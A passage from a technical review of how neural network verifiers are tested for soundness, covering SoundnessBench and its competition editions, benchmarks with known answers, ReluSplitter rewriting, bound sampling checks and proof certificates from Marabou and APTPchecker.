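The researchers conclude that the points are hard to find because they are close to the boundary. That can't be the whole explanation, because a point close to the boundary may still belong to a huge area of counterexamples that an attack could find easily. The pockets of counterexamples must also be small, or surrounded by slopes that lead attacks elsewhere. A cube that reaches 0.00026 in every direction from the planted point would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the pooling network's region. The real pocket may extend further in some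 directions, but five million steps failed to reach it, which suggests that it is also hard to enter.

### What the verifiers did

Zhou and colleagues gave each of the seven verifier configurations 100 seconds per instance. They report only averages of percentages for the planted counterexamples each configuration found. Each network has at most ten planted instances, so readers can reconstruct most of the underlying counts.

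| Configuration | Planted instances | Falsely verified | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, activation splitting | 206 | 10 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, input splitting | 206 | 7 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, activation splitting | 206 | 10 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT, input splitting | 206 | 4 | 10 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou 2023 | 206 | 29 | 3 to 12 |
| Marabou 2024 | 186 | 0 | 3 to 21 |

On the two ViTs, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT found at most 5% of the planted counterexamples in any configuration, so the hiding largely worked against these tools. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou didn't support these networks. But a counterexample hidden from one search may be found by another. The verifiers found some points that the filter's attacks had missed, and on one pooling network the share that α,β-CROWN found varied between 56% and 67% depending on the random numbers it used.

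All the false verifications occurred on the pooling, tanh and ViT networks, whose layers are less common in verification benchmarks. No configuration falsely verified any of the 137 planted instances in plain ReLU networks.

The networks are tiny by current standards, and Zhou and colleagues argue that this is an advantage. They compare their method to fuzzing, in which engineers feed a program artificial inputs to trigger faults. Many verifiers would time out on large networks or fail to load the file, and neither outcome exposes a bug. The instances are hard even at this size. α,β-CROWN with activation splitting verified 17.5% of the ordinary instances on networks with three convolutional layers, and none on the tanh networks or the ViTs.

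### The competition editions of 2025 and 2026

The α,β-CROWN team submitted a version of SoundnessBench with a simple feedforward network to VNN-COMP 2025. Every instance had a counterexample. The benchmark description, which Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, says so and adds that any "unsat" (verified) verdict probably indicates a bug. A developer who knows this can stop a tool from ever answering "unsat" on the benchmark. The tool would gain no points, since it would still have to find counterexamples, but a fault in its proof procedure would go unnoticed.

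The 2025 competition's overall totals imply that, under strict checking of counterexamples, α,β-CROWN had the top score on SoundnessBench and NeuralSAT had at least 62% of that score. Since no instance could earn points for "verified", both tools must have found planted counterexamples. The totals are consistent with at most one penalty on the benchmark, which would have gone to NeuralSAT.

The 2026 edition had 60 instances on two networks, one of them a residual network, in which some layers' inputs are added to their outputs. Its description no longer states that every instance has a counterexample, and five tools each received credit for verifying 14 instances.

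| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Penalties | No verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 | 530 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 0 | 440 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 | 210 |
| N2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 46 | 140 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 | 140 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 110 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 25 | −930 |

Mixing in 14 ordinary instances removed the most obvious way to game the test, but those instances look easy. SuperSimple verified 11 of them with bound propagation alone. A developer could guess that if simple bounds can't verify an instance, it has a planted counterexample, and the guess would nearly always be right on this benchmark. In the original SoundnessBench, more than half of the instances were ordinary, and many of those were too hard for every verifier.

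The competition version also leaves out the layers that caused problems in the original. According to Ladner and colleagues, it uses only standard operations that most verifiers support, such as fully connected layers, convolutions and ReLUs. This lets more tools take part but confines the test to the kind of network on which Zhou and colleagues found no false verifications.

### What caused the nine penalties?

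Ladner and colleagues don't explain the nine penalties on SoundnessBench. Each could be for a false verification or a bad counterexample, and the published totals are consistent with either.

Circumstantial evidence suggests that NeuralSAT's eight penalties on SoundnessBench were for bad counterexamples. Its other 86 penalties in 2026 were all on safeNLP, a text-classifier benchmark. In 2025, under strict checking, it had found valid counterexamples for 645 of the 647 safeNLP instances known to have them, without a penalty. The 2026 competition drew new safeNLP instances, 662 of which had counterexamples. NeuralSAT received credit for 573 of these, which with the 86 penalties makes 659. The competition reports for both years list the same version of its code. If that is accurate, NeuralSAT probably found violations about as reliably as before, and the organisers' check rejected 86 of its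 counterexamples. The same fault could explain the SoundnessBench penalties.

The argument has gaps. The version entry may be left over from the previous year's description, and a fault on safeNLP may not be the one that affected SoundnessBench. NeuralSAT could also have answered "verified" on eight planted instances, which would be a serious soundness failure.

Less evidence is available for α,β-CROWN. It answered all 60 instances, and the organisers rejected one answer, its only penalty in the regular track. Either it answered "verified" and missed a planted counterexample that a competitor found, or it claimed a violation and its counterexample failed the check. The check is strict about the input region, so rounding can invalidate a point on the region's edge by moving one number slightly outside. The result files that the organisers publish for each tool should settle both cases. Until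 someone has checked them, the nine penalties can't be counted as nine false verifications.

The penalty changed the ranking on this benchmark. Without it, α,β-CROWN would have had 590 points and first place, ahead of Vibecheck's 530.

### Planting against searching

In the original experiments, α,β-CROWN found at most 10 of 206 planted counterexamples. In the 2026 competition, it produced accepted counterexamples for 45 of the 46 instances it didn't verify. The two figures come from different networks, so they don't measure its progress. The competition's counterexamples may be less well hidden, and the time limit was longer, at 150 seconds on average. The developers also had a year's experience with an earlier edition. SuperSimple, which searches with a standard gradient attack, found none of the competition's counterexamples, so they do evade a basic search.

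A complete verifier will eventually find any planted counterexample, because it keeps splitting the region until the bounds show whether the claim holds on each piece. Hiding the counterexample can only delay its discovery past the time limit. As verifiers become faster, they will find more planted counterexamples within that limit.

Finding a counterexample by searching is good for a tool's users but weakens the test, because the instance then doesn't test the tool's proof procedure. If the tool finds the point through branch and bound, the instance has tested the procedure to some extent, because a bug could have discarded the piece that contained the point. The competition's totals don't distinguish the two cases. If a tool finds 45 counterexamples with an attack, the benchmark mainly tests how well it searches.

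Zhou and colleagues expect to have to update SoundnessBench. They recommend testing the planted counterexamples against every new attack and, if an attack finds them, training new networks against that attack. This works for fast attacks, but training against a complete verifier would take far longer. At 150 seconds per run, running the verifier on 20 inputs in each of 5,000 rounds would take about 174 days on one machine for a single network.

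It takes less effort to run the best verifiers after training and discard every instance on which they find the counterexample. The remaining instances may be too hard to be useful, like the planted ViT instances on which neither α,β-CROWN nor NeuralSAT reached a verdict. In the best test instances, the counterexample is hard to find, but the instance is easy enough that a verifier with a bug returns a false "verified" before time runs out. The pooling networks met both conditions for a previously unknown bug, but it is difficult to predict which networks will meet them for the next one.

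### A benchmark from a competitor

The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed both competition editions of SoundnessBench. Huan Zhang, the team's faculty adviser, and Keyi Shen, a member of the 2025 team, also co-wrote the original SoundnessBench paper. Whoever plants the counterexamples knows where they are, or at least how they were planted. The proposers could tune their own tool's search to find such points, or choose networks with layers that the tool handles well.

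There is no evidence that they did. The original paper exposed a bug in the team's own library, and in 2026 their tool lost first place on their own benchmark to a newcomer. Proposing benchmarks is also normal for participants in VNN-COMP, partly because few other people have the expertise. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular-track benchmarks in 2026.

α,β-CROWN's 45 counterexamples are weaker evidence of general searching ability than Vibecheck's 39, because Vibecheck's developers had no part in creating the benchmark. The conflict of interest affects the false verifications less, because anyone can run a network on a planted point and confirm the violation.

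An independent organiser could avoid the problem by training new networks with the published method, keeping the planted points secret, and releasing the networks only after all teams have submitted their tools. This would also stop developers from running long searches in advance and storing the counterexamples they find. Training the networks and checking that the counterexamples are well hidden takes more work than drawing a new set of images for an existing classifier.

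## How can test cases be built so that the right answer is known?

Zhou and colleagues built both planted and ordinary instances, but only the planted ones have a known answer. When a verifier times out on an ordinary instance, nobody can tell whether a proof exists. Testers can avoid this by deriving the answer mathematically. They can translate a logical formula into a network, build a proof of robustness into the weights, or copy the behaviour of a network that someone has already verified or falsified.

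### Logical formulas turned into networks

The SAT ReLU benchmark turns the translation from the complexity proofs into a generator of test cases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives the encoding for a version written as C programs. Take the formula

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂)

which requires exactly one of the two variables to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network has one ReLU per clause, which is zero when the clause holds:

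c₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) and c₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The first output is y₁ = 1 − c₁ − c₂, which equals 1 only if both clauses hold. The second output rejects inputs that are neither 0 nor 1:

y₂ = x₁ − ReLU(2x₁ − 1) + x₂ − ReLU(2x₂ − 1)

Each variable contributes its distance from 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, so y₂ is zero only if every input is binary.

| x₁ | x₂ | c₁ | c₂ | y₁ | y₂ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
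| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | first clause fails |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | formula satisfied |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | second clause fails |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | rejected as not binary |

The property to verify is that y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0 never occur together. A satisfying assignment, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, is therefore a counterexample, and the property holds exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment.

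To get a formula with a solution, the generator picks an assignment and then adds random clauses that it satisfies. To get one without a solution, the generator starts from the contradiction "x₁ and not x₁". It then repeatedly picks a clause K and a variable x that K doesn't contain, and replaces K with the two clauses "K or x" and "K or not x". Whatever value x has, one of the two new clauses reduces to K, so the formula still has no solution. The largest formulas in the C version have 144 variables and 864 clauses.

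Undoing these replacements one by one leads back to the contradiction, so every true property in the benchmark has a short proof. For 864 clauses, the proof takes 863 steps. The verifier still has to find a proof, but these instances are easier in principle than arbitrary formulas without a solution.

Rounding errors are very unlikely to cause a false violation (a wrong "falsified" verdict) on these networks. If a formula has no solution, the binary point nearest to any input fails to satisfy at least one clause, so y₁ never exceeds y₂. A tool would have to miscalculate one of the outputs by at least 0.5 to report such an input as a counterexample.

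When the formula has a solution, y₁ reaches 1 but never exceeds it. A verifier that computes an upper bound of 0.9999999 because of rounding would rule out y₁ = 1 and wrongly report "verified".

The competition version has 100 networks, half with a counterexample and half without, and a limit of 100 seconds for each. The even split discourages guessing, since a program that always answered "verified" would gain 500 points on the networks without a counterexample and lose 7,500 on the others.

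In 2026, four tools solved all 100 instances. SuperSimple received 14 penalties and CORA one. As on SoundnessBench, the penalty counts don't show whether these were false verifications or invalid counterexamples. If all 14 of SuperSimple's were false verifications, it wrongly verified 28% of the networks that have counterexamples.

Both explanations are consistent with SuperSimple's design. Its gradient attack could stop near a binary point without reaching it, and its bounds could fall just short of 1 because of rounding. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which share SuperSimple's bounds library, received no penalty on this benchmark. Comparing the published result files with the known answers would show which explanation is correct.

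The known answers added little protection in this edition. Four tools found every counterexample, so the competition's usual rule could already expose any false verification. Known answers would matter more if the formulas were made too large for any tool to solve, since the answers would still be known from how the formulas were generated. Producing a larger formula also takes far less work than training a network to hide a counterexample.

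The drawback is that the networks are easy to recognise. The clause weights are all −1, 0 or 1, so a developer could write a routine that reads the formula off the weights and passes it to a conventional logic solver. The answers would all be correct, but they would not test the verifier. According to Ladner and colleagues, SobolBox already has a separate search mode for benchmarks with binary inputs and outputs, in which it never answers "unsat".

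### Networks with a built-in proof of robustness

Troxell and colleagues build classifiers that are robust for a reason that a person can prove but a verifier may struggle to find. Their tool, VeriStress-GT, contains nine constructions, and they used it to generate 225 instances. One construction uses pairs of ReLUs that can never both be zero. In a version with a single input x between −1 and 1, let

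z₁ = x + 0.1 and z₂ = −x + 0.1

The values z₁ and z₂ always add up to 0.2, so the larger is at least 0.1. The correct class's score is the larger of ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂), and every other class's score is 0. The margin is therefore |x| + 0.1, and the property holds.

Each ReLU can still be zero by itself, the first at x = −1 and the second at x = 1. Interval arithmetic treats them separately, so it allows both to be zero at once and gets a lower bound of 0, which is not enough for a proof. The full-size instances have 100 inputs and up to 128 such pairs, and the correct class's score is the lowest of the pairs' scores. PyRAT verified all 14 instances, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2.

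| Construction | Instances | Why the answer is "verified" |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive pairs | 14 | at least one ReLU in each pair is always active |
| Exact radius | 31 | the region is smaller than the computed distance to the nearest counterexample |
| Constant on the region | 5 | the first layers send every input in the region to the same point |
| Corners | 22 | the rival scores are convex, so they peak at a corner, and they stay low at every corner |
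| Contracting convolutions | 50 | each layer shrinks the differences between inputs |
| Paired biases | 46 | ReLU(s + b) is never less than ReLU(s + c) if b > c |
| Softmax attention | 17 | the output can't change enough to close the margin |
| Linear attention | 18 | one part of the input dominates each attention row, which limits the change in the output |
| Polynomial network | 22 | a numerical search found no decision boundary inside the region |

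Troxell and colleagues describe all the labels as analytically proven, but that is too strong for the last row. For the polynomial networks, they kept an instance if an optimiser run from 50 random starting points found no place where the margin is zero. The optimiser could have missed such a point, so this doesn't prove the label. The exact-radius labels come from mixed-integer programming, which is an exact method, but they still depend on a solver that uses floating-point arithmetic. Together these two constructions supply 53 of the 225 instances.

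Most constructions have settings that make an instance harder without changing its answer. For the polynomial networks, one such setting is the degree. In a separate trial, α,β-CROWN verified all five instances at every tested degree up to 16, but only two of five at degree 22. Another is the gap between the region and a known point on the decision boundary. When the gap shrank from 0.005 to 0.0001, the number of verified instances fell from five to one.

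### Measuring why an instance is hard

A timeout doesn't show why the verifier failed to finish, so Troxell and colleagues compute five numbers for each instance, which they call its difficulty profile. The table lists these numbers for the single-input pair above.

| Quantity | What a high or low value means | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin found by sampling | low: the property nearly fails | about 0.1 |
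| Gap between that margin and the interval bound, divided by the margin | high: simple bounds are loose | about 1 |
| Share of ReLUs that can be either active or inactive | high: many cases to split | 100% |
| Logarithm of the number of distinct slopes found by sampling | high: the network behaves differently in different parts of the region | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Effective number of inputs that affect the margin | high: splitting a few inputs won't help | 1 |

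The last quantity is the square of the sum of the absolute slopes, divided by the sum of their squares. If four inputs have equal nonzero slopes and all others have slope zero, it is 16/4 = 4.

The profile can distinguish between causes of timeouts that look the same in a results table. On MNIST_fc, a set of digit classifiers, the last 16 instances have a relative gap of at least 200,000, which suggests loose bounds are the main obstacle. On oval21, an image-classifier benchmark, at most two verifiers could prove seven of the instances, all of which have an effective dimension above 1,000. The corner instances have almost no complexity by the last two measures, but verifiers take longer on them as the gap grows.

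These measurements help developers decide what to improve, but they don't test whether a verifier is sound. Three of the five use only sampling, so they can miss a small region with a low margin or unusual slopes.

### What the robust instances revealed

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on the 225 instances with a limit of 600 seconds each.

| Verifier | Verified | False violations | No verdict | Error or unsupported |
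|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

The researchers attribute many of the eight false violations to numerical tolerance. In the exact-radius construction, they compute the distance r from the image to the nearest counterexample and can set ε to 0.999r. If r is 0.05, the nearest counterexample is only 0.00005 outside the region, and a tool that allows an input error of 0.0001 may accept it as a violation. The solver that computed r could also be slightly wrong at such distances.

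The software that runs the network can also affect whether a reported input violates the property. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition problem on which five tools, including α,β-CROWN and Marabou, returned counterexamples. None of these counterexamples violated the property when the researchers ran the network as plain C code. Instances with a large built-in margin avoid this problem, because rounding can't turn a margin of 0.1 into a violation.

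The set is a weak test of soundness because "verified" is the correct answer to all 225 instances. A program that always printed "verified" would get a perfect score, so a perfect score on the 35 attention instances would be little evidence for ACT's vision transformer verdicts.

The researchers did find a false verification, but only after they built separate instances with ε larger than r, which must have a counterexample. An open-source verifier, which they don't name, combined the results for several classes incorrectly. Suppose a network should classify every input in a region as a three. Any input there that scores higher as an eight or a nine than as a three is a counterexample. The verifier checked the classes one at a time but appeared to return only the last result. If it found a counterexample for eight but none for nine, which it checked last, it answered "unsat". The verifier's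 developers approved a fix that returns "unsat" only after ruling out every class.

Regions slightly larger than r are well suited to catching this bug because they often contain counterexamples for only the nearest wrong class. In such regions, the faulty routine gives the right answer only when that class comes last. With four wrong classes in random order, it would give the wrong answer three quarters of the time.

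*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* builds test cases from networks with a single input, trained to approximate a polynomial. Each network was run on every 32-bit number between −2 and 3, about 2.1 billion values, which gave its exact maximum error in a small interval. The paper then defines six properties per network, each stating that the error stays below some limit. Three of the limits are below the true maximum, so those properties fail, and the other three are above it, so those hold. A verifier therefore can't do well by favoring one answer. Trying every value is practical only for networks with very few inputs.

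### Rewriting a network without changing what it computes

The instances described so far use artificial networks. ReluSplitter starts from an existing instance, often with a trained network, and rewrites the network so that it is harder to verify but computes the same function. The correct verdict therefore stays the same, though it may be unknown.

Li and Nguyen, in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, illustrate the rewriting with a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1), where x₁ lies between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. The sum inside the ReLU lies between 3 and 7. It is always positive, so the ReLU changes nothing and the verifier can treat the neuron as a simple sum. ReluSplitter picks a number inside that range, such as 4.5, and replaces the neuron with three:

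a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3.5)

b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 3.5)

output = ReLU(a − b + 4.5)

For any number t, ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. So a − b is x₁ + x₂ − 3.5, and adding 4.5 restores x₁ + x₂ + 1. For example, if x₁ = x₂ = 1, then a is 0, b is 1.5 and the output is 3, as before.

The verifier must now handle two ReLUs that can each be active or inactive. Standard linear bounds treat each ReLU separately, so they don't capture how the two cancel. When x₁ + x₂ = 3.5, the output is exactly 4.5, but these bounds only place it between about 3.56 and 5.44. The verifier may have to split the problem into cases to recover the lost precision.

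Li and Nguyen applied the method to 350 instances that verifiers could solve quickly. To check that the extra difficulty didn't come from size alone, they built control networks with the same number of added neurons but no added uncertainty about which are active. On the digit classifiers, the rewriting added on average 5 to 12 times the original running time, beyond any change in the controls. The median increase was at most 3 times, because many instances remained trivial. NeuralSAT solved all 41 rewritten digit instances, while α,β-CROWN timed out on 3 and Marabou on 13. Nguyen is one of NeuralSAT's developers, so an independent repetition would make that comparison more convincing.

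### When two answers conflict

A verifier that returns "verified" on one version and "falsified" on the other has made a mistake, because both networks compute the same function. The two-ReLU network from the first section shows how this can happen. Neither ReLU switches on the region from −1 to −0.5, so the margin there is linear, h(x) = 1.2 + 1.5x. A verifier can evaluate it at its lowest point, x = −1, get −0.3 and return "falsified".

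If the tester rewrites the second ReLU with an offset of 0.75, the new pair switches at x = −0.75, so the verifier may split the region there. If the verifier has the bug that puts only the right half back on the list, it returns "verified", because the margin on that half is at least 0.075. The tester can see that the verdicts on the two networks conflict without knowing the answer in advance, and running either network at x = −1 shows which verdict is false.

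Li and Nguyen found no such conflicts, although nnenum sometimes crashed on rewritten instances after solving the originals. Their result covers four verifiers on the fully connected networks and two on the convolutional ones. It is limited evidence of soundness because they chose originals that were easy to solve.

An attack can also keep the test from reaching the proof procedure. The rewritten network has the same slopes as the original almost everywhere, so an attack that finds a counterexample in one will usually find it in the other. In the example, the conflict appears only if the tester switches off the attack or the attack fails. If a counterexample is hidden too well for the tool to find, the tool may answer "verified" both times.

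A bug that affects both versions of the network also goes unnoticed. ReluSplitter rewrites layers with ReLUs but not pooling layers, so the average-pooling bug in auto_LiRPA could have produced the same false verification before and after the rewriting. Finally, the two networks compute the same function only in exact arithmetic, so rounding could make their true answers differ when the margin is extremely small.

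VNN-COMP already has material for this test. According to the description reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues, the 2025 ReluSplitter benchmark contains both original instances and rewritten versions, which have three times the time limit. The competition scores each instance separately. If the organisers also compared the versions, a counterexample found on one could refute a "verified" verdict on the other.

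### Which errors each method can catch

| | Planted counterexamples | SAT ReLU | Provably robust instances | ReluSplitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False verification | yes, on planted instances | yes, if the formula has a solution | no, unless the tester makes ε larger than the exact radius | if the verdicts conflict or the original has a known counterexample |
| False violation | only by running the network on the reported input | yes, if the formula has no solution | yes | if the verdicts conflict or someone has proved the original |
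| Failure to prove a true property | no, because the truth of ordinary instances is uncertain | yes | yes | yes, if someone has proved the original |
| Layers | fully connected, convolutional, pooling, tanh, attention | fully connected with ReLU | fully connected, convolutional, attention, polynomial | fully connected and convolutional with ReLU, including residual networks |
| Resemblance to practical networks | moderate: trained, but tiny and on random data | low: the weights encode a formula | mostly low: designed weights, though the exact-radius method also works on small trained networks | high in behaviour, though the added neurons are artificial |

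Only 20 instances in the table have a known counterexample that can reveal a false verification in attention layers. Zhou and colleagues planted these counterexamples in two tiny vision transformers. The attention networks of Troxell and colleagues are all robust, so they have no counterexamples, and neither SAT ReLU nor ReluSplitter modifies attention.

Testers can also combine the methods. For example, they could use ReluSplitter to rewrite the plain ReLU networks of Zhou and colleagues, which exposed no false verifications. Each planted counterexample would remain and be about as hard for an attack to find, but verifiers would have to split more cases. This would test the part of the verifier where losing a branch can lead to a false proof.

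## How can a verification be checked when the right answer is unknown?

Test instances with known answers can expose a faulty verifier, but an engineer usually wants to know whether the verdict on a particular network is right. Even when nobody knows the answer, a tester can compare the verifier's intermediate results with actual runs of the network, or the verifier can write out its proof for a simpler program to check.

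### Comparing bounds with actual runs

*FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining classifiers' decisions, notes that the soundness of bound propagation depends on its ranges enclosing the true values. A tester can check this by picking any input in the region being verified, running the network on it and comparing each neuron's value with its range. If any value falls outside its range by more than rounding can explain, the verifier has a bug.

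The two-ReLU network shows why this can be easier than finding a counterexample. With the sign error described in the first section, the verifier computes a lower bound of 0.2 on the margin. The margin at x = −0.7 is 0.15, so the bound is wrong, even though that input doesn't violate the property. All inputs below −2/3 violate the bound, and they make up a sixth of the region, whereas counterexamples make up only a tenth.

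The comparison can expose a bug even when the verdict happens to be right. In the invented pooling layer, where only x₃ varies, the wrong stride makes the verifier treat the second mean, m₂, as always 0. Any x₃ above 0 makes the real mean positive, so almost every random input reveals the error. If the margin were 1 − m₂ instead of 0.2 − m₂, the property would hold and "verified" would be the correct verdict. Other verifiers could not find a counterexample, and the verdict would match a known answer, but the comparison would still reveal the error in m₂.

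ACT's built-in check for unsoundness works this way, though the description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce omits how many inputs ACT samples and whether the check has found any bugs. The method works for any layer that a computer can run, including attention, so an outside tester could also apply it to ACT's 77 lone verdicts on vision transformers.

Random sampling becomes much weaker when a neuron depends on many inputs. Suppose a neuron adds 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1. Its value can range from −100 to 100, but for uniformly random inputs its standard deviation is only about 5.8. If a bug shrinks the computed range to −50 to 50, random inputs will practically never reveal it. The tester has to push the neuron towards its limits, such as by setting every input to 1. For neurons in later layers, the tester can run a gradient attack that tries to raise or lower that neuron's value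 instead of the final margin.

Checking a verifier's ranges does not reveal lost branches, because a verifier that drops the left half of a region can still compute correct ranges for the right half. The tester therefore also has to confirm that every sampled input belongs to one of the pieces the verifier settled. In the two-ReLU example, no input in the left half, such as x = −0.3, belongs to any of them. In a large network, the dropped piece may be so small that no sample lands in it.

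Comparing sampled runs with the verifier's ranges misses errors that affect both. ACT, for example, translates a network into its own internal format. If it translates a layer incorrectly and the sampled runs use the translated network, the values will fit the ranges although both are wrong. The tester can avoid this by running the original file in separate software such as ONNX Runtime, as long as the comparison allows for small rounding differences.

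When a comparison fails, developers have to find the cause, which is hard in a network with thousands of neurons. *DelBugV* helps by shrinking the failing case. It uses delta debugging, which repeatedly removes part of an input and keeps the smaller version if the failure persists. This requires checking after each removal whether the failure is still there. If the failure is a value outside its range, rerunning the comparison is enough to check this without a second verifier.

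### How a proof certificate works

Passing these comparisons doesn't prove that a verdict is correct, because the ranges may be wrong for inputs that nobody sampled. A proof certificate covers every input in the region.

Its basic step is a contradiction between linear constraints. Suppose that x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2. The second constraint is the same as −x ≤ −2, and adding it to the first gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false. No x can therefore satisfy both. Farkas' lemma guarantees a proof like this for any finite set of linear constraints without a solution, although some constraints may have to be multiplied by positive numbers before the addition. If the constraints are written as Ax ≤ b, exactly one of these statements is true:

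- some x satisfies Ax ≤ b
- some vector y with no negative entries satisfies yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0

The entries of y are the multipliers, which are both 1 in the example. Finding them takes a linear-programming solver, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

A ReLU network becomes linear once a verifier fixes which ReLUs are active, so a branch-and-bound run can produce a tree of such contradictions. Each leaf, where the splitting stops, holds the multipliers for one contradiction. For example, the property holds for the two-ReLU network on the region from −0.7 to 1. A counterexample would need h ≤ 0.

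| Leaf | Network on this piece | Combined constraints | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0 | h + x = 1.2 | (h ≤ 0) + (x ≤ 1) gives h + x ≤ 1 | 1.2 ≤ 1 |
| x ≤ 0 | h − 1.5x = 1.2 | (h ≤ 0) + 1.5 × (−x ≤ 0.7) gives h − 1.5x ≤ 1.05 | 1.2 ≤ 1.05 |

The checker confirms that the tree starts from the right problem, that every split includes both cases, and that the multipliers in each leaf produce a contradiction. These checks don't depend on how the verifier found them.

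On the original region, which starts at −1, the property is false, so no valid certificate exists. The constraints for the left leaf give only h − 1.5x ≤ 1.5, which does not rule out 1.2. A verifier that loses the left half would produce a tree with a missing case, and a verifier with the sign error would have no multipliers that work. A correct checker rejects both certificates without having to find a counterexample.

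### The first certificates, from Marabou

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added certificates to Marabou and knew of no earlier neural network verifier that could produce them. They illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs, x₁ from 2 to 3 and x₂ from −1 to 1:

b₁ = x₁ − x₂, f₁ = ReLU(b₁), b₂ = −2f₁, y = ReLU(b₂)

The question is whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. It can't, because b₁ is at least 1, which makes b₂ at most −2 and y equal to 0. Marabou's proof tree has three leaves.

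| Leaf | Assumption | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| First ReLU inactive | b₁ ≤ 0 | b₁ = x₁ − x₂ is at least 1 |
| First active, second inactive | y = 0 | y must be at least 0.25 |
| Both active | b₂ ≥ 0 | b₂ = −2x₁ + 2x₂ is at most −2 |

In the last leaf, the certificate contains the list (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0). These are the multipliers for the five equations that describe the network in this case, and adding the equations with these multipliers gives

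−2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0

The left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so it can never equal 0. Negative multipliers are allowed here because they multiply equations, not inequalities.

In a real run, Marabou may tighten the bounds on its variables many thousands of times. Storing a separate proof for each step would take too much memory, and many of the steps turn out to be irrelevant. Marabou instead keeps two lists of multipliers for each variable, one to justify its current lower bound and one to justify its current upper bound, and updates them as the bounds change. With n variables and m equations, the lists take up space proportional to n × m, no matter how often the bounds change.

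Some deductions rely on the ReLU itself and don't follow from any combination of equations. For example, a ReLU's input never exceeds its output, so if the output is at most 5, the input is too. The certificate records each such step as a lemma, along with the rule that justifies it. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 45 of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks with four properties each. Marabou returned "unsat" (verified) on 113 of the 180 instances. The certificates contained more than 1.46 million leaves, an average of about 13,000 per instance. The checker rejected 77 leaves, or about one in 19,000. But one rejected leaf is enough to fail a certificate, so only 97 of the 113 instances passed.

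The researchers then gave the 77 rejected leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose logic solver. It proved each one contradictory in under 20 seconds, so the verdicts were right and only the recorded multipliers were wrong, probably because of rounding. A rejected certificate is therefore a reason to check the verdict again, but doesn't by itself refute it.

Producing the certificates increased Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them usually took considerably less time than the original verification. The 5.7% doesn't include the effect of switching off several of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds, which Isac and colleagues did because those methods didn't yet support certificates. Marabou also simplified each problem before it began recording the proof, so the certificates don't cover errors in that step.

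The method handles ReLUs and other piecewise-linear functions, but not curved ones such as tanh. It would not have caught Marabou's false verifications on the small vision transformers of Zhou and colleagues, for two reasons. Attention layers also contain curved functions, and the certificates come from Marabou's own linear-programming solver, whereas the suspected fault lay in Marabou's interaction with the external solver Gurobi.

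### Shorter certificates and harder checks

A certificate can also leave out the multipliers. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer observe in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (NeurIPS 2025) that the main verifiers all split a problem by fixing which ReLUs are active. Their format, APTP, records only the resulting cases, so the checker must itself prove that each case is impossible.

One of their examples concerns a network with four hidden ReLUs and therefore 16 possible combinations of active and inactive. The proof lists four cases:

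| Case | Combinations covered |
|---|---|
| ReLU 4 inactive | 8 |
| ReLU 4 active, ReLU 2 inactive | 4 |
| ReLUs 4, 2 and 1 active | 2 |
| ReLUs 4 and 2 active, ReLU 1 inactive | 2 |

The cases cover all 16 combinations. The checker, APTPchecker, first confirms that the cases form a complete tree. For each case, it then writes the network, the region and the violated property as a set of constraints and uses Gurobi to test whether they have a solution. If no case has a solution, the checker certifies the verdict.

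Many verifiers can produce such a certificate because it doesn't depend on how they compute bounds. For the same reason, it doesn't show whether those bounds were correct, so the checker may certify a verdict that happens to be correct even if the verifier's bounds were faulty. If the verdict is false, at least one case contains a counterexample, and Gurobi should find that the case has a solution.

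Duong and colleagues adapted NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN to write these certificates. They tested the method on 200 instances with fully connected networks of 64 to 3,072 neurons and 200 with convolutional networks of 320 to 3,920 neurons. They allowed a total of 1,000 seconds per instance for reaching a verdict, writing the certificate and checking it.

| Verifier and checker | Fully connected (of 200) | Convolutional (of 200) | Total (of 400) |
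|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT with APTPchecker | 186 | 177 | 363 (91%) |
| Marabou with its own checker | 69 | 1 | 70 (18%) |

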